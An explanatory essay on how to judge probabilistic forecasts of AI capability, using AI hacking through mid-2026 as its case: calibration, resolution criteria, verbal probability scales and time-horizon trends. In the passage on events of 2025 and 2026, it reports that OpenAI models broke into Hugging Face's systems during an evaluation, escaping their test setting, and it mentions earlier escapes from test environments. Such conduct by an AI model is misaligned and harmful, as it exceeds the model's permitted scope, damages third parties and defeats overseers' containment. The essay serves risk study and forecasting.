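# How to judge near-term forecasts of AI capability when the outcome is uncertain

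## What is being judged, and the case of AI hacking

A forecast of AI capability is a prediction about what AI systems will be able to do by some date, such as pass a given test, do a given job or break into a given kind of computer. Companies and governments rely on these forecasts when they decide whether to release a model, write a rule or pay for better defences. Many forecasts are probabilistic, meaning they give a chance, from 0 to 100%, that a defined event will happen by a defined date. A forecast's resolution is the ruling, under criteria fixed in advance, on whether the event happened.

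In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), 67 forecasters estimated the chance that a state would use AI in an attack that disrupted critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. Their last combined estimate was 4%. The date passed without such an attack, and the question resolved No.

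Were they right? The No sits comfortably with 4%. It also sits comfortably with 1%, and not badly with 15%. A forecast of 4% amounts to the claim that, among many events with that chance, about one in 25 happens, and a single non-event hardly tests such a claim. (The 4% was also the final figure before closing, when hardly any time remained for an attack. The same number in December 2025, with six months to run, would have been a stronger statement.)

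A single outcome gives only limited evidence about which of two forecasters to trust. Suppose one gives an event 5%, the other gives it 20%, and a judge starts out trusting them equally. If the event does not happen, the judge's trust should shift only to about 54% against 46%, because the first forecaster gave that outcome 95% and the second gave it 80%. If the event does happen, the odds become four to one in favour of the second forecaster. A surprise is therefore much stronger evidence than a non-event, but it is still far from proof, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. Eighteen independent questions of this kind would all have to resolve No before the odds passed twenty to one in favour of the first forecaster.

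People judging a forecast usually have to make a decision before they know even one outcome. In May 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the AI company Anthropic, predicted that models with the hacking ability of the company's best would become widely available within six to twelve months. A hospital deciding that month whether to speed up its software updates could not wait until the following May to learn whether the prediction was right. Other forecasts take much longer to resolve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey conducted in May and June 2026, experts and experienced forecasters thought it more likely than not that AI would cause a major harm by 2050. Such a harm could happen on any day, but it will take more than two decades to establish that it didn't.

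AI hacking abilities are changing faster than evaluators can measure them, according to *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), a news release from the US National Academies. So anyone judging a forecast before the outcome is known has to rely on the wording of the claim, the reasoning behind it, the forecaster's record, and how far other informed people agree.

### Terms

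Calibration is the match between stated chances and actual frequencies, which *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) calls "the objective frequency with which outcomes occur". A forecaster who gives 10% to each of fifty events is well calibrated if about five of them happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not a single forecast, and it is not enough by itself. Someone who gives every day of the year the same average chance of rain may be perfectly calibrated and still not help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

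A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score AI systems. Cybench, for example, consists of 40 problems from four professional hacking competitions, so a system that solves 32 of them scores 80%. A benchmark is saturated when systems score so high that it no longer tells them apart. This can happen below 100%, because some problems turn out to be faulty. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the evidence on recent hacking models by the research group Epoch AI, found that two models looked about equal partly because many of the first tests used to compare them were close to saturated.

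The time horizon measures ability by the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. A system with a one-hour time horizon at 50% succeeds on half of the tasks that take an expert an hour, however long the system itself takes. Unlike a benchmark score, a time horizon has no fixed maximum, which makes it useful for extrapolation. Its growth is usually given as a doubling time. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that the British government's estimate of the doubling time for hacking ability had shortened to four months by the spring of 2026.

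Most of these forecasts come from two kinds of people. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* distinguishes superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasting, from domain experts, who know the subject. For example, a superforecaster might be an accountant who has spent years near the top of forecasting tournaments on elections and wars, while a domain expert might be an engineer who breaks into banks' networks at their request and has never written down a probability. It is not obvious which of them to ask about AI hacking. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, treats it as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much an AI model would help with a particular step of a cyberattack.

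### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

"Hacking" covers several skills, which AI systems acquired at different times. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its security. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to take control of a machine or read private data. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet, usually because the software's maker does not know about it.

Finding a flaw and writing a working exploit for it call for different skills, as Halstead and Righetti (2026) point out in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Between the two steps comes a proof-of-concept, which demonstrates that the flaw is real and that a program can be made to run into it. Cheng and colleagues stress that even then an attacker may still have no way to do harm with the flaw. Once there is a working exploit, someone still has to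 pick targets, deliver it and move through a network towards whatever is worth taking.

AI can be much better at finding security flaws than at exploiting them, as experiments with the Firefox web browser show. Early in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's strongest public model, found 22 security flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Anthropic then had the model try to write exploits for these flaws. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, at a cost of about $4,000, and both exploits worked only in a test setup that lacked some of a modern browser's defences. Whether AI seemed good at hacking at that point therefore depended on which of the two skills was being judged.

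The second judgement held for about a month, until Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the exploit experiment with Anthropic's next model in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. The model produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way on 29 more. They had not trained it to write exploits, but the ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. This matters to forecasters because it means a dangerous skill can improve sharply without anyone trying to build it.

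It is less clear whether discovery also jumped. Epoch AI found a steep rise in reported vulnerabilities after the model's release, but companies were also spending far more on finding them. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the new model. A forecast about "AI hacking" that does not name the skill could have been right or wrong in the same month, depending on which skill was judged.

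### From the 2025 expectations to July 2026

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario "AI 2027", made some of the bolder predictions of 2025. In April of that year, it projected that the best AI inside a leading company would score 80% on Cybench by December 2025 and 100% by December 2026. It also projected that the AI's time horizon, measured against a team of five top professionals, would rise from 10 minutes to five hours over the same two years.

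The British government's National Cyber Security Centre was more reserved in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025. It said AI would almost certainly make intrusions more effective, but thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and expected skilled people to remain involved. It also said that technical surprise was likely.

Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, 17 to 21 people in each round, about a more demanding capability: writing what they call elite exploits. These take over a machine remotely, with high privileges and without any action by its user, and they work against software on more than ten million systems. Respondents were asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write one with three months of full-time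 work. The median expert answered 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029, both a year earlier than in the first round.

Events over the same period ran as follows.

- June 2025: an AI system built by the security company XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard at HackerOne, a service through which firms pay outsiders for reports of flaws. By August it led the worldwide list.
- November 2025: Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80 to 90% of an espionage campaign.
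- February 2026: Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious zero-days in open-source software.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the 181 Firefox exploits. Because of its abilities, Anthropic (2026) held back a general release and gave access first to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, it became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts.
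- 21 July 2026: OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability on a benchmark. It called the event unprecedented.

The July incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies the research model as the main driver. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) records no theft of customer data. Some accounts say the incident happened while a model was being trained, but OpenAI's statement says it happened during an evaluation.

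Dean's benchmark forecasts look good. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench in April 2026, eight months before Dean's date for a perfect score. The comparison is inexact because Dean allowed ten tries per problem and set a cost limit, while the public leaderboard counts single tries.

NCSC's "unlikely" is harder to judge. The July intrusion looks much like what its analysts doubted would happen, an advanced attack with no skilled person steering it. But they were writing about the operations of hostile groups, and they gave no criteria for deciding whether a company's runaway test counts. Even if it does count, a single case can't show that "unlikely" was wrong, because unlikely things sometimes happen.

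The survey's question has not resolved. Halstead and Righetti now think the median answers look too late. They also think AI has not yet met their bar, because no single exploit they knew of had all the features of an elite one, and nobody had released a model of this strength without safeguards.

### Why this case

AI hacking is a good case, first because well-informed people thought its serious form was years away, and some said so shortly before the evidence began to point the other way. In the spring of 2026, after Mythos Preview had appeared, IAPS still wrote that agents able to run whole operations with little or no human help could emerge by the end of the decade. The Hugging Face incident came within months. IAPS meant campaigns lasting weeks or longer, so the incident does not refute its estimate, but someone who read the estimate in April would have been unlikely to prepare for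 such an incident by July.

The potential damage was large enough for even a small probability to matter. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017, which spread from machine to machine and destroyed or locked up data, cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. They think worse versions could have cost $100 billion. Both worms depended on exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency. Very few groups could have written such exploits themselves, but AI could enable many more to do so.

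Part of the outcome is now known. AI systems became able to write exploits sooner than the earlier trend implied, and Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend. The large-scale harm that many feared would follow had not happened by the summer of 2026. No attack met the terms of the RAND question by 1 July, and the one famous break-in was a company's own test gone wrong. Forecasts of ability and forecasts of damage should be judged separately, because a person could have expected the ability much too late and still been about right about the damage.

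People remember this case because it surprised them, and anyone who reasons only from remembered surprises will wrongly conclude that low probabilities are always too low. Joshua Saxe, who built the team that tested for hacking ability at Meta, said on the podcast ChinaTalk that the July incident had not much surprised him, and pointed to earlier escapes from test environments at several laboratories. That may well be true, but without a probability written down beforehand, nobody can tell whether he expected the incident or only thinks so in hindsight. The same interview discussed the opposite failure, a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that people have predicted since the early 2000s and that has never happened.

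## Turning a forecast into a claim that can be checked

A written probability is useful only if people can later agree on what event it referred to. In April 2026, a few days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published a video describing it as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". The presenter later retracted the claim. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin explained the reasoning behind it and where it went wrong. The model seemed able to find serious zero-days in all the main browsers and operating systems Anthropic had tried. The best state hacking groups can do the same, and with enough effort they can get into any ordinary person's or company's devices. He had therefore thought that the model probably could too.

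A model may find a serious flaw in every system and still be unable to combine enough flaws to break in. Only the best state-level attackers have ever shown that they can take over an iPhone remotely, and Anthropic had not published enough to establish that the model could take over fully updated Windows, Mac or Linux machines. Wiblin also assumed, without saying so, that the model would have time, computing power and some help from Anthropic's staff, and that the best-guarded military and intelligence networks would be an exception. He stands by the video's broader message that AI has become hugely important for cybersecurity, and he may well be right, but nobody could ever show that message to be false. His claim about computers was specific enough to test, and it failed as soon as someone asked which computers he meant.

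### Five things to settle before giving a number

To make a forecast checkable, its author should settle five things, in this order.

1. Name the event, in words that a sceptic and a believer would apply in the same way. In Google Cloud's *Cybersecurity Forecast 2026*, the company expects attackers' use of AI to go "from the exception to the norm" in 2026 and beyond. That sounds definite until one tries to decide what share of attacks makes a norm, and who would count them.

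2. Set the threshold. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) covers an expert survey in which a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". Nobody can measure the last of these, so people could argue for a Yes after almost any bad year. Thresholds can also move the answer more than any disagreement about AI does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by the same year, the median was 5%, and that assumed rapid progress.

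3. Fix the date, and say what has to have happened by then. No passage of time could refute the headline of NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, since "may" allows for never and "months" can mean three or thirty. An attack can also go unnoticed for a long time, so the author should say whether the attack or its discovery has to beat the deadline.

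4. State the test conditions. For a claim about ability, these are at least the model version (with its safeguards on or off), the tools it can use, the number of attempts and the token budget. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word, and the budget caps how many the model may read and write. Take the simulated network attack that Mythos Preview completed three times in ten. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who can try ten times has a 97% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰). "It can do this" and "it usually fails at this" are then both true. Tools and human help matter as much. Wiblin cites work by the security company AISLE suggesting that other models, given more computing power, better supporting software and more direction, can also find many serious zero-days.

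5. Name who rules on the outcome, and from what evidence. Some evidence has to stay secret for a while. Anthropic dealt with this by publishing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file, for vulnerabilities it had not yet revealed. When it releases the details, anyone can check that they match. The author also needs a rule for evidence that never arrives: AI Digest, which runs a survey of AI forecasts, had to void a question after OpenAI dropped the category on which it depended.

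### Four claims inside one

"AI will soon be able to hack anything" combines four claims: that the ability will exist in a laboratory, that attackers will be able to get it, that they will use it, and that serious harm will follow. The table restates each as a question with the same deadline, 1 January 2028. The thresholds are examples, and a forecaster with different worries would pick others.

| Claim | Question that can resolve | Who rules |
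|---|---|---|
| The ability exists | Will an AI model, without human help, take full remote control of a fully updated iPhone, Windows laptop and Linux server, each at least once in ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens? | The UK AI Security Institute, in a published test. If it publishes none, the question is void. |
| Attackers can get it | Will anyone be able to download a model that passes the same test? | The same institute, on the same terms |
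| Attackers use it | Will a criminal or state group break into an organisation with a zero-day exploit that an AI wrote? | A G7 government, or one of three security companies named in advance |
| Serious harm follows | Will one such break-in cost at least $1 billion, about as much as WannaCry? | The median of estimates published within a year of the attack |

"Anything" has gone, because nobody can test it. Three well-defended machines stand in for it.

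The answers can differ widely. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, attackers got hold of a capable model and used it, but no large public harm followed. The think tank BISI puts the number of organisations targeted at about 30. The Hugging Face incident involved no attacker.

Wiblin offers several explanations for why no visible disaster had followed Mythos Preview, and they differ on which step toward one didn't happen. Attackers may be unable to get the ability, either because safeguards are working or because no rival model comes close. They may have the ability but be slow to change their habits. Or the break-ins may already have happened unnoticed, in which case a question that relies on public reports will resolve No while the damage continues. Someone who says only that the fears were overblown has not chosen between these explanations. The choice matters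 because a lead over rivals may last only months, and undetected break-ins would not be reassuring.

Harm can also occur without the first step. In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC expected AI to help attackers exploit known flaws in unpatched systems, which requires neither zero-days nor the ability to hack everything. A commenter on Wiblin's article who works in intrusion detection and response made the similar point that the biggest problem was already how little time defenders have before attackers exploit a flaw. So a No to the first question doesn't settle the fourth, and multiplying the chances of the four steps will leave out some routes to harm.

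### What "unlikely" commits a forecaster to

Official forecasts often express probability in words rather than numbers. In March 1951 American intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay written at the CIA in 1964, Sherman Kent recalled that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him, and their odds ranged from 20% to 80%.

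Kent proposed that "almost certain" should mean about 93%, "probable" 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%, each with a margin. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought this gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up trying to get the whole system adopted. Such phrases were still ambiguous in 2011, when the CIA told President Obama there was a "strong possibility" that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad. When pressed for numbers, one official said 60% and another 95%, as Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) recount in *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*.

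Friedman and colleagues also measured how much accuracy is lost when forecasts are vague. They rounded 764,448 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to the coarser steps that verbal scales allow, and the forecasts became less accurate. This shows that the finer distinctions carried information, though it doesn't directly compare words with numbers, because nobody in the tournament had forecast in words.

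British intelligence analysts now use seven phrases to express likelihood, each with a published probability range. They use words rather than numbers to avoid seeming more exact than their evidence, according to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), and they rate their confidence in that evidence separately. The NCSC's May 2025 assessment used all of the phrases except "highly unlikely", which means 10 to 20%.

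| Phrase | Range | What NCSC applied it to | How it stood after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | AI continues to make parts of intrusions more effective | Right, but it could hardly have been wrong |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | The most significant development comes from AI that helps find flaws and write exploits | Looks right, given Mythos Preview |
| Likely | 55–75% | Technical surprise | Probably right, though NCSC did not define a surprise |
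| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same | No threshold, so nobody can rule on it |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "to 2027" | Arguable, because of the Hugging Face incident |
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | No sign of it |

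The row for "unlikely" matters most. It means NCSC gave fully automated attacks a chance of between one in four and one in three, which is too high to be reassuring. Kent had noted that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that "unlikely" makes it sound like something to forget about. NCSC made this worse by stating in its next sentence, without qualification, that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop". A reader can't tell whether NCSC meant this as a certainty or as a two-in-three chance. It is also unclear whether "to 2027" means the start or the end of that year.

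NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, said more advanced uses of AI in cyber operations were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". The first publicly reported campaign run mostly by AI came in September 2025, so the judgement looks sound, although NCSC never defined "more advanced" and assumed that no major AI breakthrough would occur. It also said AI would "likely" add to the ransomware threat, which leaves a 25 to 45% chance that it wouldn't. NCSC's press release left out that uncertainty and described the increase only as "expected".

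The yardstick is too coarse for small probabilities, because "remote chance" covers both one in twenty and one in a million. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe on the largest scale by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The second figure is about twelve times the first, but an analyst using the yardstick would describe both as a "remote chance".

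### The RAND question

The detailed rules of RAND's question about AI-enabled attacks matter more than its title. The answer would be Yes only if, before 1 July 2026, attackers had made substantial use of AI, a government or an established technology or security organisation had linked them to a state, and their attack had disrupted critical infrastructure in one of 19 listed countries.

Some of these criteria were easy to meet. AI-written phishing emails could count as substantial use, and credible reporting that called the attack "AI-assisted" could also meet that requirement. A two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million was enough disruption. But the question excluded attacks by ordinary criminals, pure espionage, and disruption caused only by a victim's precautionary shutdown. Ukraine was not on the list, although the background to the question mentioned 4,315 cyber incidents there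 in 2024. The attribution also had to come before the deadline, so an attack in June that a government traced to a state in August would not have counted.

So the answer of No means that in 19 countries, over just more than six months, no attack of this kind was publicly reported and attributed to a state. States may still have used AI to disrupt infrastructure without anyone reporting it in time.

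The RAND Forecasting Initiative combined its panel's 327 forecasts into a daily figure. That figure should fall as the deadline approaches, because less time remains for the attack to happen. Suppose a forecaster gave the attack a 15% chance when the question opened on 19 December and thought it equally likely on any day. Without any news, that forecast should fall to about 7% by 1 April and about 1% by mid-June, two weeks before the deadline. Anyone still at 15% by then had in effect come to think the attack far more likely on any given day.

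The panel's last figure, 4%, is strange by this logic. A 4% chance of a qualifying attack in a single day implies about a 70% chance over a month, and a panel that believed that would have given much higher forecasts earlier. Some forecasters had probably stopped updating, or weren't sure whether RAND would count something that had already happened. The public archive leaves out individual forecasts, so an outsider can't tell which explanation is right. Either way, much of the 4% probably didn't reflect the chance of a new attack.

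### The order that missed

A question can also resolve against an event that closely resembles the one forecast. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the Forecasting Research Institute's running survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030, and the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028.

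Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The institute ruled that this did not count because the models were already out. That is plainly right for Fable 5, since hundreds of millions of people had access to it. It is less clearly right for Mythos 5. NTD reported that only selected companies and testers had that model when the order came, so one could argue that its initial public release had not yet happened.

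The reverse case came later in June, when the White House asked OpenAI, before the release of GPT-5.6, to limit the model to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first request of its kind. OpenAI complied, and Fortune (2026) reported that customers would need government clearance. When the wide release followed in July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a White House official as insisting that no permission was "required or granted". LEAP's published summary leaves open whether a government has restricted a release if the company could legally have refused, and the institute said it would watch the case.

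The prediction-market question *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*, on Manifold, has different criteria from LEAP's. It covers both released and unreleased models but excludes restrictions that a company accepts voluntarily. An order like the one in June would count on Manifold but not in LEAP, while a request like the one over GPT-5.6 would not count on Manifold but might in LEAP. Neither wording is wrong, but quoting either number as "the chance that governments restrict AI" would mislead people.

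Manifold's legal test is easier to apply, but it may miss most of what governments are doing. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes an earlier White House request over Mythos that Anthropic could in theory have ignored, though doing so would have damaged its relationship with the government. Question writers can prevent some of this ambiguity by listing near misses beforehand (an order after release, a request, a ban on foreigners only) and stating in writing whether each would count. If a near miss then happens, it should change what people expect governments to do next, but not the forecasters' scores.

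### What precision costs

Each added condition makes a question easier to judge but can take it further from what people wanted to know. The State of AI Report predicts that an AI-driven attack will lead to an emergency debate at NATO or the UN. Anyone can check whether the debate took place, but governments call such debates for diplomatic reasons, so even a devastating attack might not lead to one.

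A forecast's probability can also depend on whether the outcome will be measured. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* wanted to know whether a project to end respiratory infections would succeed, so it asked an AI forecasting system whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system put the chance at 7%, partly because the US does not routinely count colds, so it might be impossible to show a halving even if it happened. RAND's question had the same weakness, because some of the probability on No was a forecast that attacks would go unattributed.

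Asking a panel of judges to settle the broad question avoids this. Many items in *Long list of AI questions* rely on a "resolution council", a group that would give its opinion where no statistic can settle the matter. The forecasters are then predicting what the judges will think, which is easy to forget. The institute behind LEAP had to revise its report and the post *Introducing LEAP* because of an error about a question framed this way.

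Even a perfectly worded question about an event may not help with a decision. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that people usually want to know what their choices would cause. Hospital managers care less about whether an attack somewhere meets RAND's criteria than about how much safer they would be if they installed updates within two days instead of thirty. No single event can resolve that, but they can get closer by asking several narrow questions that could mislead them for different reasons, such as how soon the first attacks arrive after a fix is released, how many hospitals lose service to intruders each quarter, and whether a model that anyone can download passes a fixed hacking test. If the time between a fix and the first attacks shrinks from weeks to hours, they have reason to update faster, whatever the answers to the other two questions.

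## Making an estimate of one's own from trends and past rates

A reader of a forecast about AI hacking can make a rough estimate of their own before deciding whether to believe it. The estimate needn't be better than the forecaster's. If the reader's estimate is 2% and the forecast is 20%, the forecaster must be assuming something different, perhaps faster progress or more eager attackers. The reader can then ask what that assumption is and whether it is plausible.

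The simplest estimate assumes that AI stays about as capable as it is now and that events keep happening as often as before. The next simplest assumes that the trend continues, so a measure that has been doubling every six months keeps doubling at that rate.

No change is the better starting point for rare events with no measurable trend, and the base rate gives the chance that one will happen. Something that has happened about once a decade has roughly a 10% chance of happening in the next year, and 14% in the next eighteen months. For something that has never happened, a rule from the mathematician Laplace gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) for the coming year after n years without it. A "cyber Pearl Harbor" has been predicted for some 25 years without happening, so the rule gives it about a 4% chance. Counting only from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 raises that to 17%. The longer record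 comes mostly from years when AI could hardly hack anything, and the shorter one contains very little evidence, so the true chance could lie anywhere between the two figures, or outside them.

A trend is a better starting point than a past rate when people have measured something repeatedly, it has risen for years, and the causes of the rise (here largely money and computing power) seem likely to continue. This is true of AI's hacking ability but not of the damage from AI hacking, because nobody has a series of comparable figures for the damage. It therefore makes sense to estimate the ability from its trend, then work from there to the damage in separate steps. Over very short periods, a trend and a past rate give nearly the same estimate, since even a fast trend adds little in a week.

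### How the UK AI Security Institute measures the trend

The best-documented trend comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which explained its five-step method in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

1. AISI assembles a set of self-contained hacking tasks. In each, the AI has to find and exploit a weakness, for example in a web application or in a program whose source code it can't see.

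2. It gives each task a length. For more than a third of the tasks it timed real experts. For the others it relies on experts' estimates.

3. It runs the models on the tasks with a simple set of tools and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task.

4. From the successes and failures, it estimates each model's time horizon at 80% success. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, the answer was 16 minutes.

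5. It takes the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their time horizons, meaning a curve that doubles at regular intervals.

In November 2025 this gave a doubling time of eight months, which the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* made public. By February 2026 AISI had a new estimate of 4.7 months for the period since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Leaving out any one model kept the new estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and it warned that its curve was not a prediction.

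Others have made similar measurements. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) ran models from the previous five years on five hacking benchmarks. He called it a rough exercise for his own learning. The safety research firm Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and ten professional experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Both borrowed their method from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering. METR originally found a doubling time of about seven months, a trend it revisits in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

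| Source | Skill | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Hacking | 50% | 2020 to mid-2025 | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 50% and 80% | To November 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, from The Decoder | Hacking | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, from The Decoder | Hacking | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
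| METR, original | Software | 50% | 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months |
| METR's data, as fitted by AISI | Software | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

The recent figures agree fairly well, at four to six months. This agreement supports the arithmetic more than the method, because all these groups rely on human task times and test many of the same models. The starting date also matters a lot. In the same study, Lyptus gets 9.8 months with a line that begins in 2019 and 5.7 months with one that begins in 2024.

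Comparing doubling times across studies is safer than comparing time horizons. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. If horizons double every 4.2 months, that difference equals more than fourteen months of progress. Anyone who compared a 50% figure for one model with an 80% figure for the next could easily conclude, wrongly, that progress had stalled for a year.

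### Working out when

If a time horizon starts at H and doubles every d months, then after t months it is H × 2^(t/d). Reaching a target takes d months for each doubling needed. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours is a thirtyfold increase, or 4.9 doublings. The table starts from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and the last row assumes a faster trend.

| Doubling time | Horizon after 12 months | Time to reach 8 hours |
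|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 45 minutes | 39 months (the end of 2028) |
| 4.7 months | 94 minutes | 23 months (August 2027) |
| 3 months | 4 hours 16 minutes | 15 months (December 2026) |

To reach eight hours within a year of the starting date, the horizon would have to double about every two and a half months, so the chance of arrival is the chance that the doubling time is that short. That is next to impossible only if the forecaster is very sure of the 4.7 months in the middle row.

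Suppose two forecasters both take 4.7 months as their middle estimate of the horizon's doubling time. One is two-thirds sure that the true figure is within a factor of 1.2 of that, between 3.9 and 5.6 months. The other allows a factor of 1.5, between 3.1 and 7.1 months. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the first forecaster gives an eight-hour horizon about a one in 6,000 chance of arriving within twelve months, and the second gives it one in nineteen. Within eighteen months, the chances are 9% and 27%. The two forecasters disagree widely about the early dates, which matter most to someone preparing defences, even though they agree about when the ability is most likely to arrive.

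The second forecaster's range is more reasonable. AISI got a range of 4.1 to 5.0 months by leaving out single models, but this only tests whether one model was responsible for the result, not whether the next model will follow the same trend. AISI's own estimate had fallen from 8 months to 4.7 between November and February, a bigger change than the first forecaster thought at all likely.

In April 2026, seven months after Sonnet 4.5, the 4.7-month trend implied a horizon of about 45 minutes. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, within the 2.5-million-token cap. Six tasks are too few to establish an eight-hour horizon, and difficulty depends on more than length. A few months later, AISI's *More compute, more capability* put the frontier horizon at roughly two hours under the same cap. The 4.7-month trend would have reached two hours in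 November 2026, and the eight-month trend in August 2027.

Even by this more cautious figure, the ability came about seven months early. The forecaster with the wide range had put the chance of such fast growth at about one in 20, and the one with the narrow range at about one in 8,000. Both calculations assume that Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute figure is exact, which it isn't, and AISI changed its fitting method between the two posts. The wide range made the result much less surprising, although it would not have led anyone to predict Mythos Preview.

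### What can go wrong with the trend

The top end of these scales is based on very few tasks. AISI has six that take eight hours or more, with only a few human timings for them. METR timed people on 5 of its 31 tasks of that length. Estimated times can be well off. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that an expert would need 14 hours for the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while AISI gives roughly 20 in later posts. AISI doesn't use that attack in its time horizons, but a revision of this size would add half a doubling, which would look like more than two months of progress even if the AI hadn't changed.

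Saturation makes estimates for the most capable models even less certain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours at 50% success, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 4.2 months, going from 5 to 66 hours would take almost sixteen months, so Lee could not say whether the apparent acceleration was real. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated. AISI's April result is somewhat more reliable. Mythos Preview completed every long task, so it was clearly above the trend, although saturation hides how far above.

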